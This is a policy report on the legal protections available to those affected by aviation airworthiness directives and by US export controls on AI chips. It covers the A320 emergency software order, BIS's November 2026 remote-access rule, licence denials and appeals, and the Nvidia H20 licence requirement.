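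### Challenging a directive in court

Someone who thinks an airworthiness directive is wrong can ask a federal appeals court to review it. Under section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion", or otherwise unlawful. Roughly, the judges ask whether the agency looked at the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, but they do not decide for themselves how safe the part is.

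The standard is hard to meet. The FAA had ordered the phased removal of some of Airmotive Engineering's engine cylinder assemblies, citing evidence that cylinder heads could come off in flight and cause fires or loss of control. Airmotive asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to send the matter back for a new risk assessment. The court refused in 2018, relying on evidence that the FAA had gathered over several years with several rounds of public comment, according to Justia's summary, *Airmotive Engineering Corp. v. FAA* (2018). Consultation gave Airmotive chances to object while also helping the FAA build a record that was difficult to challenge.

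Section 705 lets an agency postpone its own rule while a court reviews it, and lets the court stay the rule where necessary to prevent irreparable injury. An article in Just Security argues that a court's stay differs from an ordinary injunction, which stops the government from enforcing a rule but doesn't change its effective date.

An airline with four years to replace a transponder has little need for a stay, but a chip owner whose machines will stop working within days does need one. The owner would have to persuade a judge that losing computing time is irreparable harm, which is difficult because money can often make up for a commercial loss later. The argument would be stronger if the owner could show that customers would leave permanently or that a clinic would lose a service it needs.

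### When a licence is withdrawn or runs out

Notice and comment protects people from badly made general rules, and the APA separately protects those who already hold a licence. Under section 558(c), also in the National Archives text, an agency that wants to withdraw or suspend a licence must first tell the holder in writing which facts or conduct may justify doing so. The agency must then give the holder a chance to show that it complies, or to start complying.

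The two exceptions are wilful violations and cases where public health, interest or safety requires otherwise. The second could cover a great deal. A regulator would surely invoke it, perhaps rightly, if it believed a data centre was training a dangerous AI model.

Under the last sentence of the section, if the holder of a licence for a continuing activity applies for renewal on time and in proper form, the old licence does not expire until the agency has decided. Suppose a US agency issued operating licences for AI chips and this section applied to them. A data centre whose licences run until 30 June applies for new ones on 1 June, as the rules require, but on 30 June the agency is still checking the data centre's customers. The old licences would legally continue, but the chips would still stop, because they check the date in a signed file and a pending application does not change that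 date.

The agency would therefore have to send a short extension automatically to every owner whose application was pending. This is technically easy, but someone has to build it into the licensing system, and an owner who expected a refusal could gain some time by applying. Both drawbacks seem acceptable, because otherwise an honest owner could be shut down when an official is behind with the paperwork.

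Section 558(c) of the Administrative Procedure Act binds only government agencies, so it would not help an owner whose chips depended on a licence from a private manufacturer. An owner facing an agency that the Act does not cover might have to rely on the constitutional right to due process.

### Proposing another way to comply

US aviation regulations (14 CFR 39.19) let anyone propose a different deadline for complying with a directive, or an "alternative method of compliance", meaning a way to fix the fault other than the one the directive names. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directive (AD)* explains that the proposal must provide an acceptable level of safety. The owner cannot use the alternative until the FAA approves it.

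An aircraft is still subject to a directive even if an earlier modification prevents the owner from carrying out the prescribed repair. In that case, section 39.17 in the eCFR requires the owner to request approval for another solution.

Under the transponder directive, an airline sends requests through its usual FAA inspector or local office to a named manager. The FAA also lets an authorised unit inside Boeing approve some alternative repairs and modifications. This puts the decision close to people who understand the aircraft, but it also means Boeing employees judge departures from Boeing's own instructions.

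Chip rules could use something similar. Suppose new firmware requires each chip to prove its location by exchanging timed signals with a trusted landmark, and a data centre in northern Norway is too far from any landmark to pass. Its owner might offer quarterly inspections of every chip's serial number instead. If a regulator accepted this as equally good, the signers would also have to issue an exemption that the chip recognised.

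Somebody could buy or extort an exemption for named chips, so each exemption ought to go in a public log with reasons and an end date. An exemption would also be an individual decision, so an owner whose request was refused should be told why. Without those reasons, the right to propose an alternative would be of little use to the owner.

### The A320 software order

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 briefly pitched down without a command from the crew. The autopilot stayed on, and the aircraft lost a little altitude before continuing normally. Airbus traced the problem to a flight-control computer called the ELAC, which moves surfaces on the wings and tail. ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* reports that Airbus found intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer. In a later notice, EASA attributed the weakness to a software update.

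Airbus told airlines on Friday 28 November to change the computers, and both regulators made this compulsory the same day. EASA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive* (2025) took effect at 23:59 UTC on 29 November. It required the change before an affected aircraft's next flight after that time, though the aircraft could first make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place that could do the work. The directive gives its date of issue but not the hour, so airlines' notice before it took effect could have been anywhere from one to two days.

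U.S. airlines had less notice. The FAA sent its order directly to owners and operators late that evening, and it took effect when they received it, with no formal warning beforehand.

Reports of the number of aircraft differ because the orders covered more aircraft than needed work. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed the change. The published US order, the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), applied to 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 had the affected computer in a vulnerable configuration. For the others, the order only barred changes that would put them in that configuration. On the night itself, the estimate was 545, according to AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025).

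The A320 flight-control fix took a few hours at most on newer aircraft, where engineers could reverse the recent software update between flights. Older aircraft needed different hardware, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue*, which reported disruption as airlines hurried to finish. AirlineGeeks reported that US carriers expected only a limited effect on their schedules. The FAA estimated labour at $255 per aircraft and had no figure for parts.

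Both regulators acted before the cause was certain. Their orders described the incident, the suspected computer and the worst case, a movement of the tail surfaces violent enough to exceed the strength of the airframe. They said Airbus's preliminary assessment had identified the computer as a "possible contributing factor". Neither order mentions solar radiation. An airline's engineers could see why the regulators were worried, but could not have checked the diagnosis from the orders alone.

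An airline could contest very little before the deadline. It could propose an alternative method of compliance, but it would have had to get approval over a weekend. It could go to court, but the order took effect on receipt, so there was no future effective date to postpone, and a judge would have been reluctant to let passengers fly in aircraft with a suspect computer. EASA said it had acted without its full consultation process.

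The FAA and EASA sought comments after ordering the changes. The FAA published its order on 5 January 2026, with its reasons for finding good cause, and took comments until 19 February. EASA took comments on a draft replacement directive for two weeks in April. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive* (2026), issued on 8 July, clarified which computers were affected and accepted newer ones as a fix. The April draft already accepted newer computers, so the comments on it cannot have prompted that change. EASA published its replies to the comments.

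The emergency order had no expiry date and stayed in force for almost eight months before its replacement took effect. This did airlines little harm, since they had fixed their aircraft by then. A chip rule that blocked a type of computation would cost chip owners money for as long as it stayed in force, so they would benefit much more than airlines from a fixed end date, with renewal only after consultation.

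### Applying this to AI chips

Airlines may argue with the FAA about parts and deadlines, but they also want to prevent crashes, and an airline that cheats on a transponder repair puts its own passengers and crews at risk. Some chip owners, by contrast, would want to defeat the rule itself. If they had five years between a bulletin and a deadline, they could finish the forbidden training run and move the chips to another country.

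This is a good argument against long notice for every chip rule, but a weaker one against consultation. A regulator can ask owners whether they can get a part, or whether a firmware update will crash their clusters, while revealing very little that would help an evader. Publishing the exact signs it uses to detect smuggling could help evaders a lot.

The A320 order also shows how a regulator can limit the damage from giving notice. From its effective date, airlines could not convert any more aircraft to the dangerous configuration, whether or not they had work to do on others. A chip regulator could likewise ban anyone from starting a risky use immediately, and give existing users a month to stop or apply for an exemption. Such a freeze is not always necessary. Etihad Airways asked for one in the control-panel case, and the FAA refused because airlines held very few of the old panels as spares.

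The regulator would need to be more suspicious of alternative methods, because an evader could propose one for its weakness. It would have to let experts try to defeat each method before approving it. This would take time and money, and small owners would probably find it hardest to supply the evidence.

Secrecy is a more serious difference. The FAA lets companies mark commercial information as confidential and keeps it out of the public file, but the main facts about a faulty transponder are public. A government might restrict a data centre because an intelligence agency believes one of the centre's customers works for a foreign military. The government could publish the legal test and the technical requirement, but it might refuse to disclose the customer's identity, which is the fact the owner most needs to dispute.

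Aviation also divides authority between countries in a way that chip rules currently do not. EASA notified the FAA of the A320 fault, and the FAA adopted EASA's technical requirements but issued its own order for aircraft on the US register. Norway takes part in EASA, so its government has a role in the system that regulates Norwegian airlines. The Norwegian data-centre company with American chips must follow the US rule even if Norwegian authorities disagree with it.

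A repair like the A320's would also be harder on a flexHEG chip, which would block any return to an earlier software version. Engineers could reverse the bad update on newer aircraft within hours, but chip owners would have to keep the faulty software until enough governments had signed a corrected version.

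## The November 2026 export rule on remote access to AI chips

BIS released its remote-access rule on 16 November 2026 without first publishing a draft, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. By contrast, the FAA published a draft of its transponder rule ten months before the final version took effect.

### What the rule requires

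The first part concerns data centres that rent computing to companies headquartered in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US government's list of countries under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 countries on the list, including China, Iran and North Korea. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country now needs a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing to such companies. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking how the chips will be used.

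"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, a small cluster by current standards.

The count covers all "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. A Norwegian company with 400 H100s in Oslo and 400 in Bergen, all rented to Chinese-owned firms, would exceed the threshold if the two sites were linked but would otherwise be well under it. The law firm suggests that companies comment on both the threshold and how BIS adds up the chips.

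The second part requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. A Malaysian owner may therefore need American permission to sell used chips to another Malaysian company. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files reports, which are monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

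American law applies to the Norwegian company's chips even if a factory in Taiwan made them. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States controls certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. The November rule keeps this worldwide scope for AI chips.

In the rule's opening pages, the Bureau of Industry and Security explains that large amounts of computing can produce AI models useful for weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", because companies headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive the chips themselves. An owner can contest that reasoning more easily than the finding that Malaysia or Brazil has a higher risk of diversion, because the summary gives no evidence for each country.

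### Chips already installed and contracts already running

A data centre that was already supplying these customers has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and BIS will judge applications case by case. Because the deadline is for obtaining the licence, a data centre that applied in November has apparently still missed it if officials are considering its application on 18 February.

The 90-day period also covers only services that had already begun. Suppose two Norwegian companies each signed a large contract with the same Shanghai customer in October. One started providing its service on 1 November, and the other planned to start on 1 December. As BIS words the rule, the first company can continue until February, but the second needs a licence before it starts, even though both signed before either could have read the rule.

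A separate 30-day saving clause covers chips in transit on 19 November, subject to conditions. It does not clearly cover orders that were paid for but not yet shipped.

A data centre that misses the February deadline could keep running its existing chips but might be unable to replace or add to them.

A cloud customer has less control over the process, because the owner or operator of the data centre must apply for the licence. A provider with 50 other customers may find it easier to drop that customer than to apply, and the customer would then have to rely on any termination terms in its contract.

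### Who wrote the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy, as the rule's authors and said it was written "at the direction of" the two. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Other departments often have a say in export controls, but the agency responsible does not normally disclaim authorship.

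Press reports had described a more ordinary process. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* cited two people familiar with the matter and suggested the rule could help the department answer its critics. Both accounts may be right if the Treasury and the National Security Council supplied the text and Commerce prepared it for publication.

This matters to chip owners because their comments go to BIS, and both officials listed for questions about the rule work there. If a Malaysian company shows that the threshold is in the wrong place, BIS may not feel free to change a number that the National Security Council chose, and may not know why the council chose it. The phrase "at the direction of" also suggests that BIS could not have refused to issue the rule, even though its approval gives the rule legal force.

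*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang had resigned days earlier over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, and has since returned. The scandal may explain why BIS issued the rule that week, but not why the government wanted it, since people had been expecting it for months.

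### What the export-control statute leaves out

BIS acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Section 1762 of ECRA (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts actions taken under the act from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Commerce relied on ECRA to skip prior notice and comment, as Johnson reported. BIS does not need an emergency to do this, whereas the FAA had to find good cause and publish its reasons when it ordered the A320 repairs without consultation.

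The exemption removes nearly everything that protected the airlines.

| APA protection | Airline facing an FAA directive | Chip owner facing a BIS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Draft rule, comments and a statement of the final rule's basis and purpose | Yes, unless the FAA finds good cause to skip consultation | No |
| Written warning and a chance to comply before losing a licence | Yes, with exceptions | No |
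| Old licence continues while a renewal is pending | Yes, if the holder applied in time | No |
| Court review for arbitrary decisions | Yes | No |
| Stay while a court reviews the rule | Possible | No |

BIS can still offer some of these procedures voluntarily, and it is taking comments. It lets companies mark business information as confidential if they also file a public version. But the APA does not require BIS to answer the comments, whereas the FAA had to answer Kenya Airways.

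ECRA requires advance notice to two congressional committees, one in each chamber, explaining the intent and rationale of a change. Members of Congress may therefore hear about a rule before the companies that have to follow it do. Members can complain, and Congress can pass a law, but the section gives them no veto and does not require them to consult anyone.

The act also preserves the right to a formal hearing before BIS imposes a civil penalty. This helps a company that denies breaking the rule much more than one that objects to the rule itself, because the latter would have to break the rule first. Applicants who are refused a licence can appeal separately within BIS.

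There are decent reasons for some of this exemption. Export controls often rest on secret intelligence or on negotiations with allies, and Congress did not want a court case over every addition to a list of missile parts. These reasons apply less well to the remote-access rule, which sets out how data centres around the world are to investigate their customers. That is closer to ordinary business regulation, and much of the owners' comment on it would concern practical matters, such as how to trace a customer's ultimate parent.

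### Whether warning helps people evade a rule

Supporters of short notice argue that buyers will use any warning to stock up, as Chinese companies have done before. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared new US controls, which came that October. A year later Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling advanced memory chips from Samsung. The United States restricted those chips in December 2024.

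BIS has cut a notice period short before. It announced the October 2023 controls 30 days before they were due to take effect, but within a week the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on its main data-centre chips applied immediately.

However, the companies that bought early in 2023 and 2024 had guessed what was coming from earlier rules and press reports, not from a formal notice. There were also public signs before the November 2026 rule. The House of Representatives had passed a bill on remote access in January, and *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (Wise, 2026) advised cloud companies to expect closer scrutiny of foreign users, particularly those with ties to China. Withholding a draft probably did little to surprise a large Chinese technology company, but it may have surprised a small data centre in Norway much more.

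Evaders could still have learned details from a published draft that they could not have learned from rumours, such as the exact threshold and the five countries. The stockpiling argument is strong for shipments to those countries, because a buyer could have ordered chips for delivery before the deadline.

This argument is weaker for rented computing, which nobody can store. A customer with two months' warning could still hurry a training run or sign a contract early, and these are real drawbacks of giving notice. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, an August 2026 brief from the think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would increase its access to advanced AI computing by about 60%. If that is right, even a short delay leaves a great deal of computing available. But BIS gave existing services 90 days. It could have banned new ones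 immediately, taken comments on the rest for 60 days and issued a corrected rule before the 90 days ran out. BIS still has time to issue a corrected rule, since comments close 29 days before the licence deadline.

The claim of urgency also fits poorly with how long the problem had existed. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years". A government can reasonably want to act quickly once it has decided on a ban, because the rush to buy begins only when people expect one. But officials who have had years to prepare have also had time to ask data centres how they check who owns their customers, which they can do without publishing a draft.

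Consultation can also make a rule harder to evade. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how BIS's 2022 chip controls relied too heavily on the speed of connections between chips. Manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips with adjustable speeds, and BIS had underestimated what buyers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. Independent engineers might well have spotted these weaknesses in a draft, although a chip maker hoping to exploit them would have had good reason to keep quiet.

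The November rule may have a similar weakness. An owner with ten unlinked sites could rent 700 H100s at each to Chinese-owned companies, 7,000 in all, and stay below the threshold at every site. Deciding when two sites count as linked is a technical question, and a company that runs data centres is likely to see problems that a lawyer at the Treasury would miss.

Richard Rudometkin, head of global sales at International Computer Concepts, told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He worried that the rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". International Computer Concepts is an Illinois company with a regional base in Malaysia, but the exemption for American companies does not cover its sales to these customers, because it depends on where the buyer is headquartered.

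Rudometkin also said he supported extra safeguards against "bad players" and did not yet know whether he would lose business because of the rule. He therefore objects more to the delay and extra work than to the goal. A month's warning would have let him submit applications before orders stalled. A fast track for customers who had already passed equivalent checks would help more, and BIS could still add one without giving smugglers new information.

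### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS had given companies much more time to comply with its previous attempt at a worldwide scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). That was also an interim final rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had until 15 May to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Certain security duties for approved data centres would not have begun until January 2026.

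The comment period closed on 15 May, the same day owners would have had to start complying, so BIS could not have considered the last comments before then. Owners still had four months to read the rule, change their contracts and object.

They did complain, as did allied governments. A new administration took office on 20 January, and on 13 May, two days before the compliance date, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The change of president seems a better explanation for this than the four-month delay, though supporters of strict controls could blame the delay for giving opponents time to defeat the rule. The new government could also have dropped a rule that was already being applied. Because of the delay, owners did not have to rebuild their businesses around a scheme that lasted four months, although those who prepared early had wasted their money.

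BIS handled the withdrawal less carefully than the introduction. It left the text in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster reports confusion during that time about which parts still applied, because some of them restated older guidance. When an agency announces that it will not enforce a rule, owners are left unsure what a later government might do about their conduct in the meantime. Owners needed notice of which obligations had ended as much as notice of the new ones.

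### Whether existing law covers rented computing

ECRA gives BIS power over the export, re-export and in-country transfer of goods, software and technology, but no chip crosses a border when a company in Shanghai rents computing time in Oslo. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that until November, US export controls did not stop data centres from remotely serving customers in places where they could not have shipped the chips.

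The November rule gets around this by regulating the chips instead of the service. BIS has long been able to restrict an export because of how the buyer will use the goods, and the rule makes serving Chinese-owned companies one of the restricted uses. For new shipments, the rule is a fairly conventional use of that power.

Chips already in a data centre are a harder case. US export law defines an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's use, even if the item stays in the same place. On that basis, an owner in Oslo who takes on a large Chinese customer has "transferred" the chips and needs a licence. This argument fits the definition but stretches the ordinary meaning of "transfer", and a court might ask whether Congress intended a new customer to count as a new use.

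The argument is even harder to apply to an owner who had the Chinese customer all along, because the use of the chips has not changed since the rule came in. This may be why BIS threatens such owners with restrictions on future exports, over which its power is clearer.

If BIS treats earlier deployments, whose legal status is in dispute, as having been unlawful all along, their owners get no notice, because a reinterpretation of an old rule has no starting date. A related dispute had already begun that summer. On 31 May BIS confirmed that advanced chips sold to a foreign subsidiary of a Chinese company needed a licence, and officials then disagreed about whether the rules had ever had a gap, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). An owner who had relied on the 2009 opinion would have a good argument that BIS should apply any new reading only to future conduct.

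Congress could settle most of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which the House approved on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) tells clients that the bill would "expand" BIS's authority. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* says it aims to "clarify" that authority. The difference matters because if BIS's authority needs expanding, it did not cover the November rule when BIS issued it.

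The Senate bill covers only infrastructure services, in which a customer rents machines and runs its own software on them. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, because the same customer could train the same model on one. The House version appears to extend to finished software delivered over the internet, which could give BIS control over foreign access to American AI models as well as chips.

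Nvidia is already implementing the November rule and also wants Congress to "provide statutory authorization" for it. A company spending heavily on compliance has good reason to want a rule that a court or the next administration cannot easily remove, particularly after what happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. The request therefore does not necessarily mean that Nvidia thinks the rule is unlawful.

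Morrison Foerster advises companies with objections to raise them with BIS, directly or through a trade association, or to submit comments. A lawsuit would be difficult because ECRA rules out the usual claim that an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution, and the dispute over remote access makes the first argument at least plausible. The challenger would also have to be willing to sue the agency that decides its licence applications.

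## Export licence denials, letters to single firms and the appeal to the Under Secretary

A data centre that needs a licence under the November rule has to apply to BIS. If BIS refuses, the data centre can appeal to the Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. Companies can appeal many decisions about their own licences this way but cannot appeal a regulation, so their right to appeal can depend on which form BIS chooses.

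### From application to denial

Under BIS's *Part 750*, the regulations on licence applications, the government has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can review the application and have 30 days to make a recommendation. A department that recommends refusal must give reasons and cite the statute and regulation it relies on. If it does not do this in time, BIS can proceed as if the department had no objection.

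Departments that disagree about an application can take it to a committee of officials, then to two higher committees and finally to the President. They have five days to escalate after each decision, and each higher committee has 11 days to decide. The time limits for all the stages add up to 90 days. The count pauses while BIS waits for the applicant to answer questions, and it can also pause while American officials check the buyer or seek assurances from a foreign government. If BIS can't fix a serious gap in an application, it returns it without a decision, and resubmitting it starts a new 90-day period.

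BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2025*. In fiscal year 2023, BIS approved 85% of 37,943 applications, returned 13% without a decision and denied 580, or about 2%, according to its *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2023*. The low denial rate is partly misleading. Most suppliers do not apply if they expect a refusal, according to an Export Compliance Daily (2024) article about sales to blacklisted Chinese companies.

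Before BIS denies a licence, it must send the applicant a notice of intent to deny. The notice must give the legal basis, the specific considerations behind the decision, any changes that would make BIS reconsider, and the name of an official who can discuss the case. BIS can withhold some of the considerations for national security or foreign policy reasons. The applicant has 20 days to reply.

Suppose the Norwegian data-centre company applies for a licence to serve a customer in Shanghai, and BIS sends a notice of intent to deny dated 1 June. The company must reply by 21 June. Unless BIS tells it by 16 July that the decision has changed, the denial becomes final "without further notice", and the company may never learn why its reply was unsuccessful. It then has until 30 August to appeal.

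This is still far more than owners got before the November rule. The applicant sees at least some of the reasons while BIS can still change its mind, and may learn that BIS would accept a smaller contract.

This timetable can, however, run past the rule's deadline of 17 February 2027 for existing services. If BIS took 62 days, its 2025 average, it would answer any application registered after 17 December too late. An owner who applied on the first day, 19 November, and received a notice of intent to deny 62 days later could not appeal until the denial became final on 6 March, 17 days after the deadline.

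Licences generally last four years, but BIS can change, suspend or revoke any of them without notice. It can also stop a shipment that is already on its way and order the carrier to unload it. A company that has built its business around a licence may therefore get no warning, while an applicant for a new one gets 20 days to argue for it. BIS needs to be able to act fast if it learns that a shipment is heading to a smuggler, but it has less reason to revoke a data centre's licence without notice because a policy has changed.

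### The appeal

BIS's *Part 756* sets out the procedure for appeals. The Under Secretary must receive the appeal within 45 days, with a full written argument and a precise explanation of how the decision harms the company. The company can ask for an informal hearing, but the Under Secretary can refuse. If the request is granted, the company will normally have to travel to Washington, and it must pay for any transcript it wants.

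The Under Secretary must issue a written decision with reasons "within a reasonable time", and that decision is final. The Under Secretary can consult anyone and consider any relevant document available to BIS, but Part 756 does not give the company a right to see those documents.

Government departments have better appeal rights than applicants. A department that loses a dispute over a licence can appeal to three higher levels, two of which must answer within 11 days. An applicant can appeal to only one level, which has no deadline to answer. In fiscal year 2023, the first interagency committee reviewed 614 cases, and 45 of them went on to the next committee.

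The appeal also stays within the agency that made the decision, and the Under Secretary can delegate it to another BIS official. This may work for a plain mistake, such as confusing the customer with a similarly named company. An appeal is much less likely to succeed if BIS refused the licence because of a policy the Under Secretary supports. BIS says the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties to whom suppliers generally can't ship without a licence. In the last three quarters of 2025, BIS granted 16 new ones, although the appeal procedure had not changed.

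An earlier export statute, reproduced in the U.S. Code, let applicants appeal to an administrative law judge, an official who hears cases for federal agencies with some independence from them. The judge could decide only whether the item was on the control list, and had to hold the proceedings within 90 days. The appeal would not have helped anyone who objected to the government's policy, but it let someone outside the licensing office decide one factual question.

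Filing an appeal does not suspend BIS's decision. The company has to ask for a stay, and the Under Secretary decides whether to grant it. A stay would do very little for a company that has been refused a licence, because suspending the refusal does not produce a licence. It would be more useful to a company whose licence BIS had revoked, since that company could keep using the licence during the appeal.

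### What cannot be appealed

Part 756 excludes four kinds of decision:

- issuing, amending or revoking a regulation;
- most penalties and orders barring companies from exporting, which have separate procedures;
- refusing to remove a party from the Entity List or change its entry, and similar decisions about two other lists of foreign parties;
- deciding whether a particular licence exception covers certain military items.

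Anyone can ask BIS to change a regulation at any time, but part 756 does not require BIS to answer by a particular date or to give reasons for refusing.

A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the voting rules make this hard. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the decision to the End-User Review Committee, which consists of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury. The committee can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

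Any department on the committee can appeal a result it dislikes to more senior officials, but the company cannot. In its reply, the committee must state its decision and that the decision is final, but the regulation does not require it to give reasons. A listed company may separately be able to sue.

BIS can impose much the same restriction in several ways, and its choice determines whether the affected company can appeal. Suppose BIS wants to stop the Norwegian company from renting a large cluster to the Shanghai customer.

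| What BIS does | Warning required | Appeal to the Under Secretary |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the Norwegian company a licence | Notice of intent to deny, with 20 days to reply | Yes |
| Revokes a licence the company already has | None | Apparently yes |
| Tells the company individually that it needs a licence for this customer | None | Apparently yes |
| Amends the regulations to ban such services | None | No |
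| Puts the customer on the Entity List, then refuses to remove it | None | No |

There is a reasonable case for treating regulations differently, because if every company could appeal every regulation, one official would face thousands of appeals about the same sentence. General rules usually go through public consultation instead, but BIS can skip that step, so someone affected by a chip regulation may get neither consultation nor an appeal. BIS can also write a regulation that names only one or a few companies, in which case the number of appeals would not be a problem.

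### Whether a cloud customer can appeal

Part 756 gives a right of appeal to "any person directly and adversely affected" but doesn't define this phrase. The Norwegian company would clearly qualify if BIS refused its application, but it is less certain that the customer in Shanghai would.

The words "any person" in part 756 favour letting the customer appeal. The old statute allowed only "the applicant" to appeal to a judge, and the drafters of part 756 chose broader wording. BIS also considers the reliability of each party to a transaction, so it may refuse a licence because of what it believes about the customer. If that belief is wrong, the customer is in the best position to correct it.

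BIS's refusal binds the data centre, and the customer loses its service only because the data centre obeys, so an official could call the effect on the customer indirect. The customer seems to have the better argument when BIS refused because of the customer itself, and a weaker one when BIS distrusts the data centre's security, because every other customer could then make the same claim. A clinic whose transcription service runs on the customer's rented chips would have very little chance with this argument.

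A customer with a right to appeal may still miss the deadline, because BIS sends its notice of intent to deny to the applicant. Part 750 of BIS's regulations requires a licence holder to tell the other parties in writing about any conditions that apply to them, but it does not require an applicant to tell them about a refusal. BIS could require applicants to forward the notice, except where this would alert a suspected smuggler.

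There may also be nothing to appeal if the data centre drops the customer instead of applying for a licence, because BIS will have made no decision about either of them.

### Letters to single firms and the H20

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024) describes several kinds of letter. Some mainly warn a supplier about a suspicious buyer, but an "is informed" letter can require the recipient to get a licence for sales that would otherwise not need one. If the End-User Review Committee wants to inform a party individually instead of amending the regulations, its chair prepares an "is informed" letter for a senior Commerce official to sign.

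A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the letters treat competitors unequally. One company may be unable to sell a product to China while its rival, which received no letter, still can. The restrictions do not appear on the public control list, so a customer planning a data centre cannot look them up.

The best-known example for AI chips concerns the H20, which Nvidia had been able to sell to China without a licence. According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors dated 15 April 2025, the government told the company on 9 April that it now needed one. The requirement covered China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and companies headquartered in any of them. It also applied to any other Nvidia chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination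 of the two. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely.

Press accounts and lawyers commonly call this a letter, but Nvidia said in its filing only that the government "informed" it, and named no regulation. BIS's annual report lists its regulatory changes for those months, and none concerns the H20. BIS therefore probably used an individual notice. If so, the exclusion for regulations would not apply, and Nvidia could have appealed until 24 May, assuming the notice was dated 9 April. The filing does not mention an appeal.

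Nvidia's losses came much sooner than that, in the quarter that ended on 27 April. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold H20 stock and orders it had already placed with suppliers. Nvidia (2025) later reported a charge of $4.5 billion, almost as much as its H20 sales for the quarter ($4.6 billion). An appeal filed on the last permitted day would have reached the Under Secretary almost four weeks after the quarter closed.

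The stated reason was the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. This explains the decision, but it does not identify a buyer or explain why the risk had grown. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group which believed that Tencent had already installed H20s in a facility that very likely broke existing rules. If the government was concerned about particular buyers like Tencent, more detailed reasons and a week to reply might have allowed Nvidia to offer to stop supplying them before the requirement began.

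A stay would have let Nvidia keep selling H20s without a licence. Chinese buyers could then have taken delivery of as many as possible, and the government would have had no way to get the chips back. An Under Secretary who thought the risk was real would have had good reason to refuse a stay. A short period to reply while shipments were on hold would have been a more realistic protection.

### Samsung and SK Hynix

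The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips in China using American equipment. When the United States restricted that equipment in October 2022, BIS gave both companies waivers. It extended the waivers in 2023 by updating the companies' existing listings as "validated end-users", a status that lets suppliers ship approved items to named factories without a licence for each shipment. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Says VEU Program Is Loophole* (2025), BIS had worked closely with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting supply chains.

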